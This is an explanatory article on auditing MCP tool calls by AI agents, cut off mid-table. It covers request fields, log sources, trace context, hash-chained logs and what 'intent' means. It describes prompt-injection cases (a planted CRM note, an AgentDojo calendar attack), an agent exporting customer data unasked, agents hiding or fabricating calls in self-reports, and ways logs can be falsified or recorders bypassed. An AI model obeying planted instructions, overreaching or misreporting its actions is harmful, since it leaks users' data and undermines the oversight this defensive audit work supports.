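# Judging AI tool calls from audit logs: the context a Model Context Protocol call needs

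## What an MCP tool call is, and what a bare record of it leaves open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting programs built on language models to other software, such as mail accounts, databases and file stores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024 and about a year later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. According to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, each AI vendor previously had its own method of connecting an agent to company systems, and these methods were incompatible.

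MCP spread quickly. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the ready-made code programmers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of agents at work, but it does show that MCP is widely used.

An agent can use these connections to act as well as read. It can send mail, change a database entry or export a customer list. Companies want a record of such actions and can usually get one. The record shows that a call took place, but most of the facts needed to judge whether it should have are stored elsewhere.

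### One call from request to result

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps to complete a task. The model itself only produces text. Everything else depends on the host, the application that runs the model and holds the conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation gives Claude Desktop and Claude Code as examples of hosts. A tool is a single named operation, such as looking up the weather or exporting customer records, that a program outside the model offers. That program is an MCP server, and many MCP servers are small processes on the user's own laptop. For each server, the host creates one MCP client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server.

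Suppose a user asks the host whether they need a coat in New York. The client has already sent the weather server a tools/list request, and the server has returned a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The host gives the model this list and the user's question. The model picks the tool get_weather and writes the input, "New York". The client sends both to the server in a tools/call request. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text, "72°F, partly cloudy". The host passes that text to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call, and a long task repeats this loop many times.

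The user in this story never mentioned a tool, which is how the protocol was designed to work. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model finds and invokes them by itself, based on the context and the user's prompts. The same page recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol doesn't require this or prescribe any particular way of involving the user, so an agent can make calls for hours with nobody watching.

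### What the request contains

Here is the weather request as it could travel from client to server, written to fit the Model Context Protocol message schema (the client, coat-helper, is invented):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "id": 7,
  "params": {
    "name": "get_weather",
    "arguments": {
      "location": "New York"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
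        "name": "coat-helper",
        "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| jsonrpc | The version of JSON-RPC, a general format for requests between programs |
| id | A label for this request; the response carries the same label, so that the client can match the two |
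| method | The kind of operation, here a tool call |
| params | Everything specific to this request, which the five rows below set out |
| name | The tool to run |
| arguments | The tool's inputs, in the form that its schema lays down |
| _meta: protocolVersion | The version of MCP in use |
| _meta: clientInfo | The name and version of the client software |
| _meta: clientCapabilities | The optional features that the client supports for this request |

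A call can also include a few optional fields. Two of them, inputResponses and requestState, appear when the client retries a call after the server has asked for more information. The _meta part can also hold a token for progress reports, a logging level and identifiers for tracing a request across several systems.

None of these fields records the purpose of the call, and the core specification of 28 July 2026, the latest release on the Model Context Protocol blog, defines no field for it. The closest is an optional description inside clientInfo, which may include the client's intended use case. But that describes the software in general, so it would be the same for a harmless call and a harmful one. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also warns that the sender supplies clientInfo, that the protocol does not verify it, and that nobody should base security decisions on it.

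A company can work around the omission by adding its own keys to _meta, including one for purpose, though servers built by other firms don't have to read or log it. It can also give its tools an extra argument called "reason" for the model to fill in. The result is a stated reason, meaning the agent's own account of why it made the call, which may be wrong.

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, found no field in the request for who authorised the call or under what policy. A client that presents proof of authorisation sends it in the header of the web request, outside the message shown above.

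Sending so little is reasonable, since a weather service doesn't need to read the rest of somebody's chat. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should receive only the context they need, and the full conversation stays with the host. But this makes a call harder to judge afterwards, because the server that runs the tool never receives the request that led to it. The July version also removed sessions, so the protocol no longer gives a server a built-in way to tell which calls belong together.

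### The export call

An audit log is an organisation's running record of actions on a system, kept so that someone can check later who did what. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives the usual contents of an entry as actor, action, resource and outcome. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool usage for audit purposes but doesn't say what an entry should contain, so that depends on whoever wrote the software. Duraphe complains that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, which seems fair for logging but a little harsh for tracing, since _meta can hold identifiers. The plainest kind of entry, a bare record, has only a time, an account, a tool name, the arguments and a status.

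Here is an invented record of that kind. The tool crm_export copies entries from a CRM, the database where a sales department keeps its customer records.

| Time | Account | Tool | Arguments | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | agent-sales-01 | crm_export | All EU customers; an upload address outside the company | OK |

This line could record routine work. Companies schedule jobs for the night because nobody is using the systems then, and they send customer lists to outside firms for ordinary commercial reasons. Most people who see the line will still be alarmed, because the agent took the whole European customer list in the middle of the night and the list went to an outsider.

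The "OK" status doesn't show that a call was legitimate either. An MCP server marks a result as an error when, for example, a service behind the tool fails, an input is invalid or the request breaks a business rule. "OK" means that no such error occurred, so a successful theft gets the same status as a routine job.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) is rightly strict about what entries like this can show. In one case, a log contains a user's confirmation, and the paper allows only the conclusion that "the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account". In another, an email came from a shared account, and the paper calls whether the agent sent it "undecidable". By that standard, the export record supports only the conclusion that something with access to agent-sales-01 asked for the export and the server reported no error.

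### Four explanations

At least four stories fit the record.

In the first case, "requested", nothing is wrong. A sales manager asked the agent for exactly this export, and the upload address belongs to a mailing firm under contract with the company.

In the second, "injected", the manager asked for a summary of customer notes, and one of the notes contained an instruction to export the customer list to the address. This is prompt injection, an attack that uses text in the material an agent reads to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the material as text, so it can treat the material as instructions.

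*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes an example from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. A user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. The agent opens the calendar entry. The event's description contains an instruction to email an address that the attacker controls, and the agent sends the email. In the logged runs Shavit used, which came from a May 2024 GPT-4o model, 300 of 629 attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded in a live pilot with a current agent, so the old rate is a bad estimate for newer models. But attackers can write new text when the old text stops working, so the pilot does not show that the problem has gone away.

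In the third story, "Overreach", no one acted maliciously. The manager asked only for a count of EU customers, but the agent exported the whole list unprompted. The record also doesn't show where the agent found the upload address, which may have been left over from an earlier task.

In the fourth, "impostor", an intruder had stolen a session that the manager had already logged in to. The intruder asked for the export, and the agent did what its apparent user wanted.

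The four cases side by side:

| Explanation | Record | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 02:14, agent-sales-01, crm_export, all EU customers, outside address, OK | Close the alert, perhaps after checking that the contract covers this list |
| Injected | 02:14, agent-sales-01, crm_export, all EU customers, outside address, OK | Block the address, remove the note, find out which other agents have read it, treat the list as stolen |
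| Overreach | 02:14, agent-sales-01, crm_export, all EU customers, outside address, OK | Have the file deleted at the other end and withdraw the export tool from an agent that only needs to count |
| Impostor | 02:14, agent-sales-01, crm_export, all EU customers, outside address, OK | End the session, reset the manager's login, go through everything else the intruder did, treat the list as stolen |

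A wrong guess has serious consequences. If the security team mistakes an injection for an impostor, it resets the manager's password but leaves the note in the CRM, where the next agent to summarise the notes will read it. If it mistakes an impostor for an injection, it searches customer notes while the intruder is still logged in. If it blocks a requested export, it ruins a mailing and annoys the sales department, and if it does this every week, people will soon work around the security team.

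The example's inventor chose what to leave out of the record, but Mishra and Sharad prove a more general result about a related question, which is under whose delegation each action took place. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. Let E be the set of logged events and D the set of delegations. The relation R, a subset of D × E, pairs each event with the delegation it ran under. If none of the logged attributes encodes the delegation, then there are always two different relations, R and R′, that produce exactly the same log. This is because, with at least two delegations, the events can be assigned to them in two different ways, and the log is the same for both since it doesn't depend on the assignment.

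(The six-event illustration in the paper does not quite work. One relation gives the first delegation every event in trace A, and the other gives it every event in Google Drive, but in the listed events these are the same three. Moving any one of them to the second delegation repairs the example.)

This rules out a guarantee, but a good guess is still possible because times, tools and habits can make one assignment far more likely than another. As a remedy, Mishra and Sharad propose attaching an identifier for the delegation to each call as it happens, which would help find everything an agent did under one grant of authority. It would not pick out the right explanation of the export call, because the injected export ran under the same authority as the summary the manager wanted and so would carry the same identifier. Mishra and Sharad are clear that their model attributes actions to delegations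 and does not infer intent.

Telling the four apart therefore takes enrichment, which means adding facts from other sources to a record, at the time or later, to help judge the call. No single fact distinguishes all four cases. The conversation in the host would separate the requested export from the injected and the overreaching one, because in those two the manager never asked for an export. It would not expose the impostor, who typed a clear request. Evidence about the login might, but it would not separate the other three cases, where the login was genuine. Someone can check the company's list of suppliers the next morning to see whether the address belongs to the mailing firm. By then, the text of the note or the words the manager typed may be gone unless some part of the system kept a copy.

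## Who records a call, how the records are joined, and how far they can be trusted

The host, a gateway, the MCP server and the service behind it (the CRM, for the export call) could each have recorded the call. A gateway is a server that a company places between its agents and its MCP servers to check and record the traffic. Each of the four handles a different part of the exchange, so an investigator with only one log will lack facts that another would have supplied.

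### Four places to record a call

The host has the most context, because the manager's words, the notes the agent read, the model's choice of tool and the tool's result all pass through it. If a user refuses a call, only the host can record the refusal, because the host never sends the request to the server. But the host can't record what the server does with a request, or calls made from elsewhere. Somebody who copies the agent's credentials to another computer can call the CRM's server directly, and the call won't appear in the host's log.

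A gateway can cover every agent in a company at once. Teleport's *MCP Servers Audit Events* lists what one such product writes: an event when a session starts, one for each request or notification, and one when the session ends. Each event has a time, a user, a session identifier and the name of the application. The samples of tool calls also include the full message with its arguments. In one of them, a user called ai-user tries to write to /etc/passwd, the file in which Unix systems list their accounts, and gets "access denied". When a gateway refuses a call like this, the MCP server never receives it, so the gateway's log may be the only evidence of the attempt. The sample events don't contain the tools' answers. (One sample, for a session that failed to end properly, has its success field set to "true" right next to an error message, so it is worth reading the whole event.)

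The MCP server can record how the tool ran. Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* describes a server that writes one line when a call arrives and another when it finishes. In that format, the export call might look like this:

```
[TOOL CALL] crm_export | args: {customers: "EU", upload_to: "<outside address>"}
[TOOL OK] crm_export | 9300ms | ok
```

The first line holds the tool's name and its arguments, with passwords and similar values blanked out. The second gives the duration and either a short summary of the result or the error. Neither line includes the user, the purpose or an identifier for the call, so if two agents run the same export at once, a reader can't be sure which result belongs to which request. Logging is off until an administrator turns it on. Zscaler lets the administrator do this without restarting the server, but only later calls are logged.

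The service behind the MCP server is closest to the data. A CRM, for example, can record which entries were read, whichever program requested them. But it often can identify the reader only by the MCP server's account, and if the MCP server uploads the data elsewhere, the CRM's log will show the read but not where the data went.

Google Cloud offers remote MCP servers for services such as its BigQuery database and writes separate audit logs for each service. Calls that read or change data go into a Data Access log, which is off by default because it can grow very large, and customers who switch it on may pay extra. With the default settings, an agent could read an entire customer table through one of these servers without leaving an entry in that log.

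| Recorder | Can record | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's words, what the agent read, the chosen tool, the result, calls the user refused | What the server did next; calls from other programs |
| Gateway | Account, tool, arguments and refusals, for all agents that use it | The conversation; calls that take another route |
| MCP server | Arguments, duration, result or error | The conversation; attempts that a gateway stopped; sometimes the user |
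| Service behind it | The data that a program actually read or changed | The conversation; the agent's identity; what happened to the data afterwards |

Messages to and from a local server never cross the network, so a network gateway can't record them. The host starts the server as a program on the same machine, writes requests to its standard input and reads the answers from its standard output, two channels that the operating system gives every program. If the CRM's MCP server ran on the manager's laptop, the company might still notice the laptop fetching records and uploading a file, but that would look like ordinary web traffic. Any record of the call's details would be on the laptop.

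A recorder can also fail. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) describes a draft addition to MCP that would standardise components for checking, changing and recording messages. A recording component would run alongside the call and could never block it, so if it crashed at 02:14, the export would go ahead unrecorded. That is sensible for weather lookups but a poor choice when the call exports customer lists. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft log format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it instead requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. A company that enforces this rule must accept that a broken logger will block those actions.

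### Finding the lines that belong together

Until July 2026, MCP provided an identifier, Mcp-Session-Id, that helped group calls to the same server. The client opened with a handshake, in which the two sides exchanged protocol versions and supported features, and the server replied with the identifier. The client attached it to every later request, so an investigator could search for it to find the rest of the session.

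Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of both the handshake and the session identifier in the revision of 28 July 2026. They were removed to make servers easier to scale. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a session tied a client to one running copy of a server, and all the copies had to share a store of sessions. Now any copy can answer any request. The loss to investigators is real but limited, because a session never covered more than one server. An agent that read notes through one server and exported customer records through another had two unrelated identifiers.

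Other changes in the revision also affect what a log contains.

| Change | Consequence for a log |
|---|---|
| Clients should give their name and version with every request | Any single line can carry the software's (unverified) name |
| Requests over the web must carry the method and the tool's name in headers, outside the message | A gateway can log the tool without opening the message, and servers reject requests whose headers and message disagree |
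| The project deprecated MCP's own logging feature, through which servers send log messages to clients | New servers should write to standard error, a third channel for messages, or use OpenTelemetry; the old feature works for at least another year |
| After a broken connection, the client must send the request again with a new identifier | One intended export can appear as two calls |
| A server that needs more information asks for it, and the client repeats the call with the answer | One export can appear as two requests |

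The headers are convenient but contain little detail. A gateway that reads only these headers would record crm_export and miss the upload address, unless the tool's author had used a new option that copies chosen arguments into headers. The last two rows matter to anyone counting log lines, because two export records a few seconds apart could mean two thefts, a dropped connection or a request for confirmation.

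A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Any log that keeps arguments will then contain the handle, so a reader can link the calls that share it. This works only where the server's author has added handles, and it doesn't connect the server's log to the host's.

The revision documents trace context for that purpose. A trace is the set of records from one piece of work. Each record, called a span, describes one step and identifies the step that caused it. Three keys in the _meta part of a request carry this information. The traceparent key holds the identifiers, tracestate holds extra data for particular tracing products, and baggage holds any other values the sender wants to pass along. Several programs already used these keys, and Model Context Protocol made the names official so that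 nobody would add a prefix to them and break the connection between logs. OpenObserve points out that the keys also reach local servers because they travel inside the message.

Here is a traceparent value from an example by Model Context Protocol:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

It has four parts. The first, 00, is the format version. The 32 characters after it are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task. The next 16 identify the span that sent the request. The final 01 means the sender is recording the trace.

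Suppose the export call carried this value. The host had created the trace ID when the task began, and it created the span 00f067aa0ba902b7 for the call to crm_export. The MCP server keeps the trace ID, makes up a new span ID for its own work and notes the host's span as the cause. When it queries the CRM's database, it sends the same trace ID with its own span ID, and the database repeats the procedure. The spans other than the host's call are invented:

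| Record | Trace ID | Own span ID | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host: the task as a whole | 0af7…319c | 5b8e13f0c47a2d96 | none |
| Host: call to crm_export | 0af7…319c | 00f067aa0ba902b7 | 5b8e13f0c47a2d96 |
| MCP server: runs crm_export | 0af7…319c | 3c1d9e5f7a2b4c60 | 00f067aa0ba902b7 |
| CRM database: reads the customers | 0af7…319c | 8e4f20b1d6c93a75 | 3c1d9e5f7a2b4c60 |

A search for the trace ID now finds all four records, and the last column shows their order. The search also finds the agent's other calls in the same task. If one of those calls read a customer note shortly before 02:14, the investigator knows which note to open first.

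The chain stops at the first program that ignores the trace ID. If the CRM does, the investigator has to match its log to the server's by time and account. The format also doesn't prevent a client from attaching another task's trace ID, so a shared ID is a good lead but weak proof that two records belong to the same task. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces to save space. A sample is enough to find slow servers, but the call an audit needs may be missing from it.

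Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, another draft submitted to the IETF, want to use trace context for audits across companies. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If all three companies record what they received and passed on under a common identifier, the user can find out at which step the request for a cheap flight was lost. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that existing trace context would have to be extended to cover identity, delegation and current permissions. They also warn that the identifier lets the services involved piece together a user's activity.

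### What standard tracing leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with software, for collecting traces and other measurements. Its conventions fix field names so that one company's tools can read another's records. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists names for the method, the protocol version, the resource address and the session ID. The newest version of MCP no longer supplies the session ID.

In OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the span for a tool call contains the tool's name and type, the kind of operation and an identifier for the call. Arguments and results are left out unless a company opts in. Recording chat history and the model's inputs and outputs is also opt-in, and TrueFoundry (2026) treats it as a policy decision for each company. The default is defensible, since arguments and chats are full of personal data. But a default span of the export call, which would contain less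 than even the bare record, would show crm_export running at 02:14 and omit both the EU customers and the outside address.

Some software records nothing until somebody sets it up. The official Python kit for MCP gained tracing in March 2026, but it saves spans only if the user configures OpenTelemetry (Kludex, 2026, *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests*). The tracing conventions had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry. Greptime (2026) warns that names may still change but considers the core ideas settled enough to build on.

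Some evidence suggests that named fields are worth the effort. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in artificial agent logs and searched for them. A text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 lines, only one of them correct, while a search on a named field returned just the correct line. But the text search was crude and they chose the questions themselves, so the gap would probably be smaller against a decent commercial log system.

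### The agent's account and an independent one

An agent that writes its own log can leave things out or get them wrong. Sharif allows self-recording only at the two lowest of five trust levels, where no one else vouches for the agent's identity. At the higher levels, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider an agent's own records useful to its operator but not enough to settle a dispute with an outsider.

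Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, keep both kinds of record and compare them. In their Agent Execution Record, the agent writes down its tool calls and, for each step, why it acted, what it learned from the result and what it concluded. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure states that it wants to rule out a network problem, looks up the server's address and concludes that the network is fine. A company with thousands of such records could use them to find out how often its agents change plans after the first step. The records still contain only the reasons the agent states, and how reliable those are is a separate question.

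Vispute and Kadam place three recorders around the agent, so the record of its tool calls doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The first is a small program wrapped around each local MCP server. It logs every request and response passing through standard input and output, which a network gateway doesn't capture. The second is a hook that logs each shell command just before it runs, and the third logs files that appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. Vispute and Kadam say that it can't disable the shell recorder either. That seems optimistic, because a shell command can normally remove such a hook, although the recorder would log that command first.

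After the session, a program called the reconciler checks the agent's account against the three logs:

1. Every call in the logs should appear in the agent's account, and every call in the account should appear in the logs. A call found only in the logs is hidden, and one found only in the account is fabricated.
2. The tool names should match.
3. The inputs should match. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reports searching the region Montreal when its request actually said Ashburn.

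The result is a fidelity score between 0 and 1, with separate rates for problems such as hidden and fabricated calls. How well this works is unknown, because Vispute and Kadam describe a preliminary deployment and an evaluation plan but report no results.

For the export call, the reconciler would expose an agent that reported counting EU customers when the log contained a crm_export call with an outside address. The mismatch could come from overreach by the agent, or from an injected instruction to export the data and not report it. An agent that truthfully recorded the export would get a perfect score even if an attacker had ordered the export, because the score measures only whether the agent described its actions correctly.

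### Hash chains

A good recorder doesn't prevent someone from changing the log later, and an intruder who has just taken a customer list has an obvious motive. The usual defence is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short value. The same data always gives the same value, a single changed character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that produces the same result. In the format from Sharif, each record includes the hash of the record before it:

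prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a set of rules for writing a record in only one way, so that two programs hashing the same record get the same hash. "hex" means the hash is written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its prev_hash is empty.

Suppose the export call is record 2, and the intruder replaces the upload address with the mailing firm's. Record 3 still holds the hash of the original. Anyone who checks the chain computes the hash of the altered record 2, compares it with the value in record 3 and finds that they differ. The intruder can correct the value in record 3, but this changes record 3, so record 4 no longer fits, and so on to the end of the log. (Sharif's format stores only a hash of a tool's arguments, so the address itself would sit in a separate store. Changing it there would produce a mismatch too.)

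Someone who controls the entire log can rewrite everything from record 2 onwards and produce a chain that passes the check. The defender therefore needs something the intruder can't reach. Sharif offers signatures, timestamps from an outside authority, and a hash of the whole session that can be stored elsewhere.

Bindschaedler and colleagues go further. Their recorder collects events in groups of 100, called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It hashes every event, then hashes these hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value is left, the root. The root depends on all 100 events, yet an auditor needs only seven other hashes to confirm that one particular event was among them, and never has to see the other 99. The roots then form a chain of their own:

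R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the root of group t, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. For the first group, which has no predecessor, the recorder uses a string of zeros. The events stay private, but the recorder publishes each R_t on a public blockchain, where the company can't quietly change it.

To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues altered ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events and counted how often a check detected the tampering.

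| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions for different readers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The undetected 10% were changes to the last event in the log, which can't be checked this way because no later event stores its hash. That event was one of ten positions tested, but an intruder doesn't pick positions at random and will often want to change the newest event, so the share missed could be higher in a real attack.

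The Merkle trees appear to solve this completely, partly because the test used 10,000 events, which fill exactly 100 groups. The last event was therefore already in a finished group with a fixed root. In a live log, the newest events would usually be in an unfinished group. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a log with its end cut off after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

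These protections add little overhead. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with every protection on, against 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. They estimated that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting sufficient, and that would be enough for the export call. A blockchain becomes useful when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on who would settle it.

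Organisations may prefer to use a transparency log if they can agree on one. This is a register whose operator can add records but can't change or delete them. The log gives the sender a receipt for each record, and then nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed in that form. Kühlewind and Birkholz combine transparency logs with attestation, which is verifiable evidence of the software and settings a machine was using when it produced a record. An auditor could use this evidence to check that the company's gateway was running the published recording program and not an altered copy.

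### False statements in an intact log

A hash chain can detect changes made to a record after it was written, but not whether the original record was accurate. If the host records that the manager confirmed the export when the manager did not, every check on the chain will still pass. If an administrator later corrected that entry, the check would fail.

Times can be false in the same way. Sharif's format has a field for whether the recorder wrote an entry before or after the action, because a note that somebody approved the export is much weaker evidence if it was written after the export. A recorder could write the approval at 02:20, give it the time 02:13 and label it as written beforehand. The draft forbids this, but the hashes would still match. A timestamp from an outside authority would help by showing that the entry arrived at 02:20, six minutes after the call.

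A chain also can't reveal a record that nobody wrote. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their design can't detect an event missing from within a group if the recorder never received it. They suggest attestation of the gateway as future work, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. They also concede that once an intruder controls the machine, nobody can trust its new entries, though the old ones remain protected.

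The best check on a false record is a second record kept by someone with no reason to repeat the falsehood. If the agent's host logs a count of customers and the CRM logs a read of every EU entry under the same trace ID, at least one of the records is wrong or incomplete. In one project that WorkOS describes, the agent signs its request and the server signs its response, so each side keeps proof of what the other sent. Neither method helps if a service refuses to record or if all the operators collude, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say their design solves neither problem. Within a single company, one person may be able to falsify every record, because the same administrator often has the password to the host, the gateway and the CRM.

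## What "intent" means here and where evidence of it comes from

If every recorder had worked and nobody had altered a log, the security team would know exactly what agent-sales-01 did at 02:14, but not whether anyone had wanted it done. People who design logs for agents usually call this missing fact "intent", but they use the word to mean different things.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use "intent" for the tool name and arguments that the model proposed. Vispute and Kadam use it for the agent's explanation of why it took a step, and Kühlewind and Birkholz use it for what the user wanted, as expressed in a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. A company filling in an "intent" column for the export call could write "crm_export, all EU customers, outside address", "preparing the customer mailing", or the words the manager typed. The tool name and arguments mostly repeat the bare record. They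 help check that the call that ran was the one the model proposed, but they can't show that anybody wanted it.

### Five things called intent

The user's request is what the person using the agent asked for. The operator is the organisation that set up the agent, and its standing purpose is the job it gave the agent in advance, such as answering the sales department's questions about customers. The agent's current plan is the series of steps it has chosen and not yet finished. The agent's stated reason is the explanation it writes for a call. Anyone who plants an instruction in the material an agent reads also has an aim, and the agent's plan can come to serve that aim while the user's request stays the same.

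| Called "intent" | Where to read it | How far to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The conversation in the host | Good evidence of what somebody typed under the user's account, though the words may be vague and the typist an impostor |
| The operator's standing purpose | The agent's written instructions and settings | Reliable about what the company set up, but often too general to settle one call, and sometimes out of date |
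| The agent's current plan | Plans saved by the host; the order of the calls | The agent may have departed from a saved plan, so the calls themselves are firmer evidence |
| The agent's stated reason | An extra argument in the call, or the agent's own log | A lead to check against other records |
| The aim behind a planted instruction | The planted text; the address that received the data | Good evidence of what the attacker wanted the agent to do, but seldom of who the attacker is |

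To judge whether the export was legitimate, an investigator needs the user's request and the operator's purpose, because these come from the people the agent works for. The agent's plan and stated reason explain its behaviour but don't show that the export was legitimate, since an agent can have a clear plan and a sensible reason for doing something nobody asked for.

The four explanations of the export call differ in what the manager wanted, but the agent could give much the same reason in each:

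| Explanation | What the manager wanted | The agent's plan | A reason the agent might state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | The export | Export the list and upload it | "Sending the EU customer list to the mailing firm" |
| Injected | A summary of customer notes | Export the list, as a note instructed | "Sending the EU customer list as the account notes require" |
| Overreach | A count of EU customers | Export the list while counting | "Exporting EU customers to complete the sales request" |
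| Impostor | Nothing; the intruder typed the request | Export the list and upload it | "Sending the EU customer list to the mailing firm" |

In the injected case, the stated reason would help a lot because it refers directly to the notes, but the agent could just as easily not have mentioned them. In the impostor case, the stated reason may be sincere, in that the agent followed the instructions in the conversation.

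The operator's purpose doesn't distinguish the four either, though it changes how surprising the call is. Any bulk export is worth checking if the company set up agent-sales-01 to answer questions about customers, but the same export could be routine if the agent was set up to run mailings.

### Wanted and permitted

Whether somebody wanted a call is a separate question from whether the agent had permission to make it. The CRM carried out the export without an error, so the account's access rights presumably covered it. The same is true of the injected export and the overreaching one, neither of which the manager wanted. Conversely, a manager may want a customer list sent to a mailing firm when company rules forbid it because the firm's contract has lapsed.

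In the design from Kühlewind and Birkholz, an auditor checks whether the agent's behaviour matched what the user wanted and whether it stayed within the permission in force at the time. For evidence, the auditor uses Interaction Records, which contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, and separate Authorization Transition Records, which contain changes in permission. In one of their examples, a user approves a change that lets an agent write to a calendar it could previously only read. The record of that change would show whether the agent was allowed to add an event on Tuesday, but not whether the user wanted one.

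A click on "Yes" in a chat window is weaker than it looks, both as permission and as evidence of what the user wanted. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that such a confirmation is not permission by itself. The agent has to turn it into a grant from the authorization server, the service that decides what the agent may access. How well the click shows what the user wanted depends on the question on the screen, so Bindschaedler and colleagues record the approval prompt along with the approver's identity and the time. If the manager approved "Export all EU customers to this outside address?", the click is strong evidence that the manager wanted that export. If the prompt was "Allow crm_export?", the manager may have thought the agent was fetching a few names.

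### A vague request, a scheduled job and a change of mind

The export call is an easy test in one respect, because in each story somebody typed something definite. People are often vaguer. Suppose the manager had written "Please sort out the spring mailing." Even if the host kept every word, a reviewer couldn't tell from the message whether the agent should have sent the full European list to an outside firm that night. The department may always do its mailings that way, or the manager may have wanted a draft of the letter.

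The security team can next check the rest of the conversation, where the agent may have asked what the manager meant. The standing purpose and earlier mailings can also help. The team can ask the manager too, although a manager who has just learned that the list leaked has a reason to remember a narrower request. If none of this shows what the manager meant, it is fair to conclude that the request left the question open, and the company should make its agents ask before they export anything.

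A scheduled job has no conversation. For example, a scheduler could start the agent that makes the export call at two in the morning, with the instruction "Send the weekly customer update to the mailing firm." In Kasselman and colleagues' draft, an agent can receive its task from a user, a system or another agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise accept that the "user" of a run may be another program.

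In that case, the wish came from whoever set up the job, and the evidence of it is the job's definition and change history. The definition is good evidence of the instructions the scheduler gave the agent. It is much weaker evidence that anyone still wants the job done, since its author may have left or the mailing firm may have lost its contract. An intruder could also have edited the job last week, so the investigator needs to know who last changed it and who approved the change. If the upload address isn't in the definition, the agent got it from somewhere else, and the investigator needs to trace that source.

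A task can also change while the agent is working. For example, the manager might ask for a count of EU customers, read the answer and then write "Good, now send the whole list to the mailing firm." A log that kept only the opening message would make the export look like overreach. If the manager then added "Wait, hold it until Monday" and the agent sent the list anyway, a log without that last message would make the export look fine. A reviewer has to compare each call with the request as it stood when the agent made the call, which requires the full conversation with reliable timestamps.

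Kühlewind and Birkholz apply the same thinking to permission. They describe an agent that orders stock for a company over days or weeks while policies change and new approvals come in. Anyone who replays the Authorization Transition Records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. A user's wishes need a similar history, but they are harder to replay because, while permissions change through definite events, a user can change a task with a remark like "actually, never mind the French ones".

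Investigators should distinguish a change of plan from a change of task, because an agent may change its plan while its task stays the same. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent is trying to find out why users can't reach a database. It discovers that the listener, the program that accepts connections, is down on one machine, so it drops its original plan, investigates that machine and finds that the machine ran out of memory. The new plan served the same goal better. If agent-sales-01 switched from summarising notes to exporting customers, a saved plan with the reason for the switch would show roughly when things went wrong. Investigators could then open the notes the agent had read just before the switch.

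### Sending the purpose along with the call

The evidence described so far sits mostly in the host, out of reach of anyone who has only the server's log. Kühlewind and Birkholz make it one of their two main principles that an audit must link what the user wanted to what the systems then did, even when several companies are involved. They do this with references between records. Each action carries the identifier of the Interaction Record that led to it. Applied to the injected export, with identifiers in the style of their examples, the records might look like this:

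| Record | Identifier | Refers back to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
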